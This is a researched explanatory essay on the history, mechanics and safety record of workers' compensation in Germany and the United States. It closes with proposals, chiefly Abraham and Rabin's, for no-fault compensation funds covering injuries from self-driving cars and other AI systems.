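# Workers' Compensation as a Model for Compensating Injuries Caused by AI

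## How Germany and the American states replaced the injured worker's lawsuit

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays people for injuries they suffer at work, whoever was to blame. The payments are certain but limited, and in return most workers cannot sue their employer. Americans often call this exchange the "grand bargain." Germany adopted the first national system in 1884, and the American states followed from 1911. Legal scholars and policy researchers now propose similar schemes for injuries caused by AI systems. Workers' compensation was meant to fix a particular kind of lawsuit, and how well the comparison with AI holds depends partly on that purpose.

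### The negligence suit

An American worker hurt in 1900 had to rely on tort law, under which an injured person sues whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In these cases "wrongfully" nearly always meant negligently, that is, without reasonable care. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) lists what reasonable care required of an employer: safe premises and equipment, competent coworkers, proper rules, and warnings about danger. The worker had to prove that the employer had failed to provide one of these and that the failure had caused the accident. If he proved both, he was in theory entitled to his lost wages, his medical costs and a sum for pain and suffering.

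Even then the employer had three defences. Under contributory negligence, even slight carelessness by the worker ended the claim. Under assumption of risk, he could not recover for dangers ordinary in his trade, or for unusual ones he knew about and had accepted, so a steeplejack who fell off a steeple would probably get nothing. The fellow-servant rule defeated the claim if a coworker had caused the accident. If a miner was hurt in a roof fall because a coworker had propped the roof badly, he could sue only the coworker, and that suit might be worth little.

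Judges built these rules in the first half of the nineteenth century. According to *Historical Development of Workmen's Compensation* (Doherty, 1973), the courts were alarmed at what might follow if one employee could recover from the employer for another's neglect. Fishback and Kantor cite a more favorable explanation from the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner. On this view, each rule put pressure on the person who could prevent the accident most cheaply, and a worker who knew his job was dangerous could ask for higher wages and buy insurance with the difference. That argument holds only if workers can buy the insurance and afford to go to court, and few could do either. A final decision could take four years, and the witnesses were usually fellow workers who feared for their own jobs.

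The best-known figures on what employers paid come from Pittsburgh. Crystal Eastman, an investigator with legal training, went through the coroner's files on all 526 work deaths in Allegheny County in the year from July 1906, then set out to find the families. Her *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910) reports what employers paid after the deaths of 235 married men. Fifty-nine families received nothing, and another 65 received $100 or less, which would pay for a funeral. Even with generous guesses about pending suits and untraced settlements, Eastman found only 20 families that received more than $2,000. Of eleven men who lost an eye, one got $200 and the rest got less.

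Pittsburgh was not unusual. Fishback and Kantor compiled samples of fatal accidents from five states and found that a little over two-fifths of the families received nothing from the employer. The average payment across all families, including those who received nothing, was 56 percent of one year's earnings.

These numbers are only partly evidence that the law failed by its own standards. In the surveys of accident causes that Fishback and Kantor collected, employers were negligent in at most 48 percent of cases and often in far fewer. Courts that followed the rules strictly would have turned away more than half of the families, a larger share than actually received nothing. Most cases never reached a court, and a Minnesota study found that 89 percent of fatal cases were settled outside it. Families therefore often received something when the law entitled them to nothing, but the payment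 rarely came close to their loss.

In a May 1910 speech, which the archive Speaking While Female reprints as *Work Accidents and Employers' Liability* (1910), Eastman drew a different lesson from her own count of what caused workers' deaths. Nobody was responsible for roughly 30 percent of the deaths. The dead man or a fellow workman was responsible for another 30 percent, the employer or his foremen for 30 percent, and both sides for the remaining 10 percent. A rule that pays only when someone is at fault pays nothing for the first group, however well the courts apply it.

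### Germany, 1884

Germany had run into the same trouble earlier. A liability law of 1871 made railways pay for accidents without proof of fault, but workers injured in factories, mines and quarries still had to prove that the owner or a supervisor was to blame. Employers came to dislike the law as well. NPRI's *How a Prussian Junker's power obsessions framed modern work-comp systems*, a polemical history from a free-market think tank in Nevada, describes court rulings of the 1870s that widened damages and removed the contributory negligence defence. By the end of the decade, it says, many more industrialists were being sued or risked being sued.

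Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor, had banned the Social Democrats' organisations in 1878 and saw accident insurance as a way to win their voters over to the state. German History in Documents and Images, a collection of translated sources, includes a speech in which he defended the accident bill to the Reichstag, the German parliament. He claimed credit for social reform for his government rather than the Social Democrats, and he assured liberals, who disliked state interference in private firms, that the bill was no "socialist fad". During the same years he blocked stricter rules on factory safety and working hours. He was willing to protect workers through insurance because it left employers in charge of the workplace.

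The bill passed at the third attempt, on 6 July 1884. DGUV's *Brief History*, from the umbrella body of today's German accident insurers, calls it the first of its kind in the world. The law replaced each employer's private liability with a collective insurance of all employers in a trade. Every firm it covered had to join an employer-run association for its industry. At first the law covered only especially dangerous work, such as mines, factories, shipyards and chimney sweeping, according to *Unfallversicherungsgesetz vom 6. Juli 1884* on the German trade-union history site Gewerkschaftsgeschichte. Farming and forestry followed in 1886. Employers alone paid the contributions, which varied with the size of the firm and the danger of the work. In exchange, a worker could sue his own employer only if a criminal court had found that the employer caused the accident on purpose.

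Employers did not bear the whole cost of accidents, because their accident associations did not pay for the first 13 weeks. During that time, an injured worker drew on the sickness insurance that Germany had introduced a year earlier. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions to that insurance, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Health insurance! Badge*. The sickness fund paid half of wages, and from the fifth week the employer raised this to two-thirds for accident victims. From the fourteenth week, the employers' association paid a pension of two-thirds of previous earnings for total disability and proportionally less for partial disability. Since most injuries heal within three months, workers paid much of the cost of common, minor accidents, while employers paid for the rare and expensive ones.

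### The American states, 1908 to 1949

American reformers first tried to fix the lawsuit. Congress passed an employers' liability act for railroads in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck it down because it covered workers outside interstate commerce. Congress passed a narrower act in 1908. *(Re)assessing the Grand Bargain* (Spieler 2016) describes how the 1908 act abolished the fellow-servant rule for interstate railroad workers and weakened the other two defences. These workers still had to prove negligence, but they now had a fair chance of winning, and they never felt the same need for workers' compensation as other workers did. Railroad workers still sue under the 1908 act.

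The states did something similar, though less thoroughly. In their chapter *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (2000), Fishback and Kantor count seven states with laws limiting employers' defences outside the railroads in 1900, and 23 by 1911. Judges limited the defences too, as in Washington State, where a 1902 decision stopped employers from pleading assumption of risk when they had illegally left a machine unguarded. By 1910, liability insurance there had risen from 45 cents to $1.50 per $100 of payroll, even for a new plant with every safety device. Across the country, state supreme court cases about workplace accidents outside the railroads rose from 154 in 1900 to 490 in 1911, and employers could no longer predict what an accident would cost them.

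New York was the first state to try the European approach on any scale. Governor Charles Evans Hughes appointed a commission in 1909, with Eastman as its secretary, and in 1910 the legislature passed the commission's bill for compulsory compensation. The act deliberately covered only eight kinds of dangerous work, including railroading, tunnelling and steel-frame construction. It paid four years' wages for a death, up to $3,000, and half of wages for a disability, up to $10 a week for at most eight years. After an accident, the worker could still choose to sue instead. Eastman gave two reasons for keeping the act narrow. The commission left manufacturers out as far as it could because they could fairly complain that rivals in neighbouring states would not bear the same cost. Nearly all the lawyers it consulted also thought that a general act would be unconstitutional, but that a state with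 the power to forbid a dangerous trade could surely set conditions for it.

Despite the act's caution, New York's highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911, in Ives v. South Buffalo Railway, because it allowed the "taking of the employer's property without his consent and without his fault" (quoted in Spieler). The next day, the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory fire killed 146 garment workers in New York City, most of them young women (ExplorePAHistory).

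Other states went ahead anyway. Fishback's table of state laws lists nine for 1911, including those of Wisconsin, New Jersey, California and Washington. Most legislatures got around Ives by making the system elective. Employers could stay out, but those who did faced negligence suits without the three defences. By 1913, 21 of the 25 states with compensation laws had made them elective. New York's voters amended the state constitution, and the legislature passed a new compulsory act the same year.

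The Supreme Court upheld that act in New York Central Railroad v. White in 1917. The justices found that it was not arbitrary to replace employers' liability for negligence with a duty to pay "moderate and definite compensation in money to every disabled employee." They cautioned that they were not approving every scale of payment, however small, and left open what would count as too little. Nobody in the case had complained about the amounts. By 1921, 43 states had workers' compensation laws. Mississippi, the last of the then 48 states, passed one in 1948.

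### What each side gave and got

Under the new acts, injured workers were paid without having to prove that the employer was at fault, and their own carelessness no longer barred the claim. They gave up the right to sue, and with it full wages, damages for pain and suffering, and the small chance of a large jury award. Benefits were typically half to two-thirds of wages, under a weekly ceiling and after a waiting period. Employers had to pay for accidents that were nobody's fault or the worker's own. In return they got immunity from suits and a cost that an insurer could calculate in advance. The clearest losers were workers with strong cases, who might have done better in court.

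The exchange depends on two legal devices. One is the coverage trigger, the link between an injury and an activity that entitles the victim to payment. In most American acts the injury had to arise "out of" and "in the course of" employment. "In the course of" meant that the worker was doing what the employer hired him to do when he was injured. "Out of" required a causal link to the work, and a Massachusetts court, which Spieler quotes, held that the danger must be "peculiar to the work and not common to the neighborhood". Most early acts also required an accident, meaning something sudden, and excluded diseases that build up over years.

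Disputes continued under the trigger, but instead of negligence, lawyers argued about whether the accident had happened at work, what the worker's weekly wage was and how badly he was hurt. Courts had to decide whether sunstroke, typhoid or nervous shock qualified. These questions are usually easier to settle than fault, because it is usually clear where and when someone was working. A man whose hand went into a factory press during his shift does not need an expert to connect the injury with the job.

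The other device is the exclusive remedy, the rule that the no-fault payment replaces the right to sue. New York's 1910 act lacked it, which would have left employers paying for every accident while still facing the strongest suits. Under the later acts, the rule generally protects only the employer, so a worker injured by a defective machine can collect compensation and also sue the manufacturer. Spieler points out that the rule left so few suits against employers that judges more or less stopped developing the law on what an employer owes a worker, while the rest of tort law continued to develop for a century.

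### Whether it was a bargain

Employers and workers both gained from exchanging the right to sue for fixed benefits, but only legislation could make the exchange binding. Many employers tried to do it by contract, asking workers to waive the right to sue in advance. Courts refused to enforce these waivers, reasoning that workers who had not yet been hurt might accept too little for their rights, and twenty-eight states passed statutes making such waivers unenforceable. Employers could instead offer benefits after an accident, but then workers with weak claims accepted them and those with strong claims sued.

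Fishback and Kantor argue that the main organised interests each came to want that legislation. Employers wanted certainty, and the National Association of Manufacturers endorsed workers' compensation in 1911. The American Federation of Labor, the main union body, had preferred to strip employers of their defences, but it changed its mind in 1909 after seeing how little of the insurance money reached injured workers even where it had succeeded in doing so. Insurers' workers' compensation premiums grew from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, while they lost about $41.5 million in liability premiums.

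Workers in some industries appear to have paid for their new benefits through lower wages. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) compares wages across states and years as the laws came in, holding constant things like product prices and skill. Hourly earnings fell by 2.16 percent in coal mining and 1.60 percent in lumber, but the effect in the unionised building trades was indistinguishable from zero. The benefits were also small. An insurer in New Jersey in 1911 could expect to pay out about 1.2 percent of a manufacturing worker's annual earnings. For each extra cent of expected benefits, coal miners' earnings fell by about 1.7 cents, which is roughly what the insurance cost their employers, so on this estimate the miners bore the full cost.

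Union membership seems to have protected wages within coal mining as well, though this result is less certain. One estimate shows a large wage cut for non-union miners and almost none for union miners. Another shows about the same cut for both, unless it excludes the years from 1916 on, when the war disturbed the membership figures.

Fishback and Kantor conclude that even workers who paid for the new coverage came out ahead, because insurers had been unwilling to sell individual workers enough accident insurance. Families in states with the new laws kept much smaller savings against misfortune, which suggests that they felt safer. These findings are a good argument that the exchange was worth having, but weaker evidence of whether workers agreed to it.

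The historians Roy Lubove and James Weinstein, both writing in 1967, argued that employers supported the laws to secure labour peace and to head off courts that had begun to side with the injured. Fishback and Kantor accept that employers had such motives but reject the idea that either side captured the legislation. They note that the state commissions that studied the question typically balanced employer and union representatives, and that unions insisted on legislatures setting the benefits because they could bargain there as a group. But unions represented about a tenth of the labour force, and wages fell mostly among the other nine-tenths. Most states excluded farmworkers and domestic servants, and many excluded small firms. New Mexico excluded 69 percent of employees. Spieler prefers to call the result a truce in a continuing war, which seems about right for the organised groups. Most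 workers had no say in the negotiations, and in Germany, where the workers' own party was banned, there was hardly any negotiation.

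## How claims are paid, how premiums are set, and what the record shows

Workers' compensation covers nearly 150 million American jobs, but each state has its own benefits, dispute agency and rules about which injuries count as work-related. No federal law sets minimum standards. The basic steps of a claim are similar enough across states that one example can illustrate them.

### From injury to payment

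Suppose a warehouse worker who earns $1,200 a week breaks a leg during her shift. She reports the injury to her employer, who notifies the insurer. The insurer makes the initial decision on whether to accept the claim, or the employer does if it is large enough to insure itself. Nobody has to establish whether the employer was careless. Once the insurer accepts that the injury came from her work, it pays her medical bills, in principle all of them.

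About three-quarters of claims pay only for medical care, because the worker is back before wage benefits begin. In Georgia, the 86,665 medical-only claims in 2025 cost about $1,550 each, while the 28,097 claims with wage benefits cost about $58,500 each, including medical care, based on figures in the Georgia State Board of Workers' Compensation's *Annual Report* (2026).

The broken leg will be one of the expensive claims. Under the typical state rules described in the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Workers' Compensation* (2024), wage benefits start after three to seven days, and a long absence may entitle her to benefits for those days too. She gets about two-thirds of her gross wage, or $800 a week, and nothing for pain and suffering. Over ten weeks at home, she receives $8,000 against $12,000 in lost wages. The benefit is tax-free, so if taxes had taken a fifth of her pay, her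 weekly take-home income falls from $960 to $800.

Her benefit also depends on her state. In January 2022 Mississippi capped the weekly benefit at $551.02, which is less than half her wage, while Iowa's cap of $2,005 would not have reduced her $800 benefit. If she first returns to lighter work at $750 a week, she typically gets two-thirds of the $450 difference in wages, or $300.

Once doctors expect no further recovery, the state's rules for permanent damage apply. Some states pay for the physical impairment, whatever happens to the worker's earnings. Others pay for an estimated loss of earning capacity or only if she actually earns less, and some mix these methods. Scheduled benefits, which a table fixes in advance, are the simplest to calculate. If the table allows 200 weeks for a leg and a doctor finds that she has lost a tenth of its use, she gets 20 weeks at $800, or $16,000. An office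 clerk with the same wage and injury gets the same amount, although he can go back to his desk and she may never carry boxes again. Paying for actual wage loss avoids this problem, but someone then has to work out, perhaps for years, what she earns and why.

If the insurer rejects the claim or stops paying, the worker can take it to the state agency. Typically an administrative judge hears the case, and either side can appeal to a board and then to the courts. Most claims don't need a lawyer, but Spieler notes that in many states a worker with a complicated claim cannot get through the process without one, and that in most systems the fee comes out of her benefits. Many permanent disability cases end in a settlement, in which the worker takes a lump sum, releases the employer from further liability, and bears the risk that her injury will get worse.

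States also protect workers when an employer or insurer cannot pay. Guaranty funds, usually financed by solvent insurers and self-insured firms, take over the claims of insolvent ones. Many states have another fund for workers whose employers illegally had no insurance.

### How much of the loss it covers

The academy's latest count, *Workers' Compensation* (Murphy and Welch, 2026), reports that the system paid $64.1 billion in benefits in 2023, a little under half of it for medical care. The system cost employers 98 cents per $100 of covered payroll. The academy put employers' total costs for 2022 at $103 billion, while workers and their doctors received $61.7 billion. Much of the difference goes to insurers' expenses and profits, though premiums also pay for benefits that fall due in later years.

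Benefits were 60 cents per $100 of wages in 2022, down from $1.65 at their highest point since 1982. Injuries have also become rarer, so this drop does not prove that injured workers get less than they used to. Murphy and Welch warn against using their data to judge whether benefits are adequate.

Other estimates address that question more directly. The American Public Health Association's *The Critical Need to Reform Workers' Compensation* (2018) puts the system's share of the costs of work injuries at about 21 percent, with most of the rest falling on workers, their families and public programmes. A cruder comparison gives about 30 percent. Spieler cites a National Safety Council estimate of $206 billion for the full cost of work injuries in 2013, and benefits the next year were $62.3 billion. The share depends on which costs are counted, but both figures are far below two-thirds.

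One reason is that lost earnings continue long after the benefits stop. *Adding Inequality to Injury* (2015), a report from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, puts the average loss at nearly $31,000 over ten years, even after benefits. Bruce Wood, a former general counsel of the American Insurance Association, pointed out a difficulty with such figures at an industry conference covered by Carrier Management. As more time passes after an injury, it becomes harder to tell whether a worker earns less because of it or because of a recession or a company reorganisation. A study can deal with much of this by comparing injured workers with similar uninjured ones who live through the same recessions, but an insurer handling one claim has no such comparison.

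Social Security Disability Insurance, the federal programme for people who can no longer work, pays some of the cost. Among its recipients aged 51 to 61, 37 percent were disabled by an accident, injury or illness at work, according to a study of 1992 survey data that Spieler cites. David Michaels, who had recently stepped down as head of OSHA, told the same conference that work-related conditions cost the programme $12 billion. Wood replied that the programme had grown because the workforce was ageing, more women were working and the eligibility rules had loosened. He may be right about the growth, but his reasons do not explain why so many recipients were disabled at work.

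Many injured workers never file a claim. Spieler told the conference that in studies of people treated in emergency rooms for amputations, 20 to 40 percent had not filed for workers' compensation. Undocumented workers may be afraid to file, and others may not trust their employer. People with less obvious injuries probably file even less often, since an amputation is easy to recognize and its cause is rarely in doubt.

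The system does worst with diseases. Spieler cites estimates of about 50,000 American deaths a year from past exposure to hazards at work, such as asbestos and silica, compared with roughly 4,500 from injuries on the job. Michaels said almost none of the people with chronic illnesses from such exposures seek compensation. Those who do must usually show that work more likely than not caused the disease. Suppose 40 of every 100 lung cancers among workers with a certain exposure come from the job, and no test can identify which 40. Applied strictly, the rule pays none of the 100 workers. If the number were 60, all 100 could collect, including the 40 whose cancer was not caused by work.

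David Deitz, a former medical director at the insurer Liberty Mutual, called this 50 percent line arbitrary. He also pointed out that nearly everyone eventually gets back pain and osteoarthritis, and that it is unfair to charge the whole cost to whoever employs them at the time. Congress has set up separate programmes for a few diseases, including one for coal miners with black lung and another for nuclear workers. Workers no longer have to prove fault, but they still have to prove causation, which can be just as hard when a disease develops slowly.

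### The cutbacks and the opt-outs

Benefits have risen and fallen over time. Inflation reduced their value in the 1960s, and in 1970 Congress created a national commission to examine the state laws. According to Leeth (2012), in *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, the commission encouraged the states to raise their benefits, costs then rose, and many states changed their programmes again in the 1980s and 1990s.

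Wood described those later changes from the insurers' side. States capped disability benefits, set fees for medical treatment and gave employers more say over which doctors workers saw. Many also began to require that work be the major or predominant cause of an injury. In Spieler's example, two workers each hurt their back lifting a 70-pound box, but one of them already had a bad back. Under this stricter rule, only the worker without the earlier back problem gets compensation, although both are off work without wages.

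In October 2016 the US Labor Department found that over the previous decade states across the country had limited benefits, made claims less likely to succeed or discouraged workers from applying. It called this a "race to the bottom," in passages quoted in WGBH's *Labor Report Urges Study of a Federal Role in State Workers Comp* (2016), and wanted to explore federal oversight and federal minimum benefits. According to Spieler, each state tries to match its cheaper neighbours because nobody agrees on what level of benefits is too low. New York's commission had worried about the same competition in 1910.

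Wood replied that the states had faced a real crisis. Costs were rising rapidly, insurers were leaving the voluntary market, and courts kept widening the definition of a work injury. He argued that the system will not last unless employers are willing and able to pay for it. This is a reasonable defence of what states did in the early 1990s, but a weaker one of cuts made after costs had fallen. PropertyCasualty360's *Workers Comp Market Remains Strong in 2026 Despite Emerging Pressures* (2026) reports another year of underwriting profit for insurers, with premiums down 0.2 percent in 2025.

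The cost argument also assumes that employers bear the cost. Spieler told the conference that every economist she knows thinks workers ultimately pay, through lower wages. Viscusi and Moore (1987), in *Workers' Compensation*, studied the trade-off between wages and benefits in a 1977 survey and concluded that workers were getting less income insurance than would have been best for them. They did not account for the possibility that better benefits make people less careful.

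Employers also worry about fraud. Leeth writes that the higher benefits may have led to more fraudulent claims, which is a plausible guess but not a measurement. Some workers surely exaggerate back pain. But the amputation studies point to a large error in the other direction, among people who could not have faked their injuries.

Some employers wanted to leave the system. Texas has always let them, but employers there who opt out can be sued for negligence. In 2013, Oklahoma allowed employers to write their own injury plans and still keep their immunity from suits. Employers could define which injuries their plans covered, so workers could lose both the state's benefits and the right to sue. The Oklahoma Supreme Court struck the law down in 2016, in a case brought by a department-store employee, because it treated injured workers at those firms differently from other injured workers. Wood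 also opposed opt-outs, which he saw as a break with the grand bargain. He presumably had a commercial reason as well, since insurers lose customers when employers leave.

### How a claim changes the premium

Workers' compensation is also supposed to make work safer by charging employers for their workers' injuries. An insurer starts with a rate for the firm's trade. At $3 per $100 of payroll, a firm with a $2 million payroll has a base premium of $60,000. Under experience rating, the insurer then multiplies this by a factor that reflects the firm's own past claims. With a bad record and a factor of 1.25, the firm pays $75,000 a year, which is $27,000 more than the $48,000 it would pay with a good record and a factor of 0.80.

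The factor moves much less than the claims do. A simplified version of the formula is

factor = 1 + Z × (A/E − 1)

where A is what the firm's claims actually cost, E is what the insurer would expect from a firm of that size and trade, and Z, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the insurer gives to the firm's own record. With Z at 0.25, a firm whose claims cost twice the expected amount gets a factor of 1.25. A firm whose claims cost a fifth of the expected amount gets 0.80.

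For a small firm, Z is close to zero. If it is 0.05 and the base premium is $6,000, doubling the firm's claims adds only $300 to its bill. Many of the smallest firms have no experience rating at all, because their claims records are weak evidence of how safe they are. In a workshop with ten people, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious injury in a year, such an injury happens about once a decade. Nine years without one could be due to the owner's care or just to luck. Insurance protects the owner from bad luck, but it also removes most of the financial reward for preventing injuries. Large firms that insure themselves, by contrast, pay for every claim in full.

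Employers can also lower their premiums without making work safer, by reporting dangerous jobs as safer ones. *The Wages of Irregular Tasks* (Makowsky and Bacon, 2023) used federal accident investigations to identify tasks that were supposedly outside the worker's job. When states raised benefits, which also raised the cost of insurance, workers earned more for bearing the risk of death in these tasks. Makowsky and Bacon take this as evidence that firms misreport jobs in this way.

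### Whether work became safer

Germany ran the first large test, and its design was poor. *Incentives that Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2012) studies the employers' accident associations from the 1880s to 1914. Each association sorted its plants into risk classes and charged every plant in a class the same rate, regardless of the plant's own record. If a firm contributed a tenth of its association's income and its accidents cost an extra 1,000 marks, its own bill rose by about 100 marks and the other members paid the remaining 900. Most firms contributed far less than a tenth, since the average iron and steel association had about 6,000 plants. In this respect the new system was worse than private liability insurance before 1884, which had often taken a firm's own history into account.

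The classes were also crude. One association in the Rhineland and Westphalia charged metal smelters and gun-drillers the same rate, although its own statistics showed that gun-drillers faced more than twice the risk. Associations could impose surcharges on dangerous firms but rarely did, partly because doing so caused trouble with their members.

By 1914 the associations were recording 9.7 accidents per thousand workers, more than double the rate at the start. But deaths fell slowly and serious injuries fell by about half from the mid-1890s, while minor accidents rose, possibly because workers reported more of them. In their main estimates, Guinnane and Streb found that a 10 percent increase in the number of risk classes cut deaths by 7.9 percent and serious injuries by 12.2 percent. A 10 percent increase in spending on safety inspectors and enforcement cut deaths by 1.5 percent and serious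 injuries by 1.8 percent.

The estimated effect of inspectors is smaller than that of risk classes, but more reliable. In the simpler year-by-year estimates, more spending on enforcement still goes with fewer deaths, while the effect of extra risk classes is indistinguishable from zero. The large effect of risk classes appears only when the researchers use each association's past claims and membership to predict how many classes it would adopt, and they concede that this method is probably weak for the classes. German safety therefore seems to have owed at least as much to rules and inspections as to prices.

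Workers' compensation laws were associated with more deaths in American coal mines. Fishback compared death rates in 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, machinery and strikes, and found a 28 percent rise under the laws, as Fishback and Kantor report. A separate study by the economist Buffum put the rise at 19 percent. Better reporting might explain some of it, but deaths are difficult to hide. In factories, the laws seem to have helped, or at least done no harm. A study of 26 states from 1900 to 1940 found fewer deaths from machinery after the laws were introduced. When Buffum reanalysed those data with other methods, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance.

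Fishback and Kantor's explanation is that mine owners paid miners by the ton. A miner could earn more by finishing a load before he propped the roof, and compensation meant his family would no longer be left with almost nothing if the roof fell. The owner could stop him only by hiring many more supervisors, because a foreman needed a whole day to visit sixty men underground. A factory foreman could see sixty men in two hours, and the company could put a guard on the machine. Paying the claims was cheaper for mine owners than hiring the supervisors. Fishback and Kantor add that miners were no worse off, since they had chosen to trade safety for higher earnings. That is true only if the miners judged the danger correctly, and the death rates do not show that they did.

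The evidence for the later period is more favourable. In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, Viscusi and Moore (1989) combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that the fatality rate would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. Every state had a compensation law by then, so they reached this figure by comparing different benefit levels and extrapolating to zero benefits. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that higher benefits reduced deaths than it is of how much deaths would rise if benefits were abolished.

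These findings are consistent with each other. Charging employers for accidents works where they can prevent them cheaply and keep the savings. German manufacturers could often prevent accidents but kept almost none of the savings. American mine owners stood to gain lower premiums, but they could not cheaply control what miners did at the coal face. By 1982 benefits were higher, so a death cost the employer or insurer more.

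Nonfatal injuries are harder to study than deaths, because better benefits also give workers more reason to report them. Most modern studies find that reported injuries rise when benefits do, but Fishback and Kantor note that none can fully separate extra injuries from extra reports. Employers, by contrast, have a reason to discourage claims. Keeping a $20,000 claim off the firm's record lowers its premium by the same amount whether the firm prevented the injury, persuaded the worker not to file or got the claim rejected. Safety News Alert's *Does your owner/CEO/CFO really get it when it comes to workers' comp?* suggests that some executives think first of controlling medical costs and challenging claims, and may then see less need to spend on prevention.

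The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2026) reports that paid claims per full-time worker have fallen by 42 percent since 2004. Safer machinery and a shift towards less dangerous jobs probably explain much of the decline, but paid claims would also fall if more injured workers gave up on their claims or never applied, so the figure may overstate the drop in injuries.

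## Proposals to make AI companies pay for physical injuries without proof of fault

Scholars have worked out the workers' compensation idea in most detail for self-driving cars. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes that carmakers pay for nearly every injury from a driverless car, even if nothing was wrong with the car. This is a form of enterprise liability, which makes a business bear the injury costs of its activity even if it was careful. Kyle Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026) proposes similar treatment for medical AI and robots. Both proposals draw explicitly on workers' compensation and would take away most of the victim's right to sue.

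### Why not leave it to the courts

Most crash lawsuits today are about a driver's mistake. The American road safety regulator, which Abraham and Rabin cite, links 94 percent of crashes to human choice or error. When the car drives itself, there is usually no careless driver to sue, so the victim has to show that the car was defective. If the alleged defect is in the design, the victim generally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident.

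If a self-driving car hits a cyclist because it failed to detect him against a bright sky, his lawyers need experts to show that different software would have detected him and that the carmaker could reasonably have used it. The carmaker may treat its code as a trade secret, and software that learns from road data keeps changing. Abraham and Rabin think such arguments would cost far more than they are worth. Car-injury suits were already expensive when people did the driving. In a 1986 RAND study they cite, victims received only 52 percent of the money spent on such suits.

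Mark Geistfeld, another tort scholar, suggested a simpler test in 2017. If testing showed that a company's driverless cars were at least twice as safe as ordinary ones, and the company warned buyers about the remaining risks, nobody could sue it over the design. Abraham and Rabin found this too lenient. If driverless cars cut accidents by 80 to 90 percent, as some forecasters expected, almost every carmaker would pass. They added that a chainsaw guard can be badly designed even if it makes the saw twice as safe.

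Abraham now seems more hopeful about the courts. In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that a court can often decide whether a company behaved reasonably or a design was defective without knowing what went on inside the AI system. They apply this argument to self-driving cars, among other cases. They want different rules for different uses of AI, chosen from negligence, products liability, strict liability and "legislatively-created approaches". A no-fault scheme would presumably belong in the last group.

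This is compatible with the 2019 scheme, which kept ordinary lawsuits until driverless cars were common. But if courts can handle these cases, the argument for a no-fault scheme must be that it is cheaper and quicker than a lawsuit, or that it pays people whom no lawsuit would help.

### The scheme for driverless cars

Abraham and Rabin would start their scheme once a quarter of all vehicles registered in the United States were highly automated, a threshold they call a placeholder. They would wait because they think it unfair to put a new technology under much stricter rules than the cars that still cause most accidents. Highly automated cars are those at Levels 4 and 5 on the industry's scale, which never need a human to take over, although Level 4 cars work only in certain places and conditions. Abraham and Rabin leave out Level 3 cars, whose drivers must take over on request, because each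 crash would again raise the question of whether the driver reacted in time.

The United States is far below that threshold in late 2026. It has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, and Americans buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new vehicle were highly automated, it would take more than four years for such vehicles to make up a quarter of the fleet. The forecasts available in 2019 varied widely. One predicted that highly automated vehicles would take over completely within two decades, while another predicted that they would make up 40 to 60 percent of the fleet by the 2050s.

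Once the scheme began, a federal fund would pay for any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated car. The wording resembles the "arising out of employment" test in workers' compensation. The fund would cover passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, but not property damage, which most owners insure against anyway. Congress would have to pass the scheme as a single national law so that states could not undercut one another as they have with workers' compensation.

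Fault would still matter in some cases. The fund would not pay for injuries if it could prove that an owner caused them by negligently skipping a software update. It would also pay nothing to a pedestrian who stepped directly in front of the car, because Abraham and Rabin would say that the injury did not arise from the car's operation. Workers' compensation more readily covers careless victims. Abraham and Rabin expect few such cases, but the fund's lawyers would have a reason to find more.

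The fund's payment would be the exclusive remedy. A passenger could not sue the carmaker or the company that made the brakes, even if the brakes had failed. A worker, by contrast, can normally sue the manufacturer of a defective machine. Abraham and Rabin want to avoid disputes over whether the brakes or the driving software caused a crash, and they would leave the carmaker to settle that question with its supplier.

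The proposals would preserve a few kinds of lawsuit. Victims could seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct, where state law allows them. They could also sue outsiders, such as a hacker who took over the car or a vandal who dropped something on it from a bridge. The scheme would not apply to crashes caused by the owner's modifications to the car.

### What victims would get and carmakers would pay

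The benefits Abraham and Rabin suggest are much more generous than those of workers' compensation. The fund would cover unlimited medical costs, less small copayments such as $25 for a doctor's visit. It would replace up to $1 million in lost wages. For permanent or long-term injuries, it would also pay up to $500,000 for losses such as pain, with the amounts set by a table. The family of someone who died would get up to $1 million.

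A passenger who earns $70,000 a year and can never work again, with 20 years left until retirement, loses $1.4 million, leaving aside inflation and pay rises. The fund would pay $1 million, leaving her $400,000 short unless the car's buyer had bought extra cover, which Abraham and Rabin would allow up to perhaps $10 million. She could also get money from the table, but only for the injury's effects on her life apart from her earnings. If she had lost $600,000 in earnings, the fund would have replaced all of it, while workers' compensation at two-thirds of wages would have paid $400,000, or less if her state's weekly ceiling applied.

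The ceiling on compensation for lost wages is partly meant to protect poorer buyers. Every buyer would pay for the scheme through the price of the car, but only high earners can lose several million dollars in wages. Without a ceiling, poorer buyers would help insure richer ones. Abraham and Rabin admit that $1 million is too little for some young people with severe injuries.

Carmakers would finance the fund, at first according to their share of the market. Once there were enough claims to calculate rates, each would pay according to how often and how badly its cars injured people. Until then, a company with a fifth of the market that prevented $10 million of injuries would save only $2 million. Germany's accident associations had the same weakness, although a large carmaker would bear a far bigger share of the cost of its own accidents than one ironworks among thousands did.

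Under Abraham and Rabin's proposal, a company would sometimes pay even though it did nothing wrong. If two driverless cars collide because one failed to signal its position to the other, each carmaker pays for the people in its own car. This gives the company whose equipment worked a reason to find ways of avoiding cars that fail to signal, which a negligence rule would not. Abraham and Rabin doubt that these charges would slow the technology down, because the expected profits are large and the charges would be easier to predict than lawsuits.

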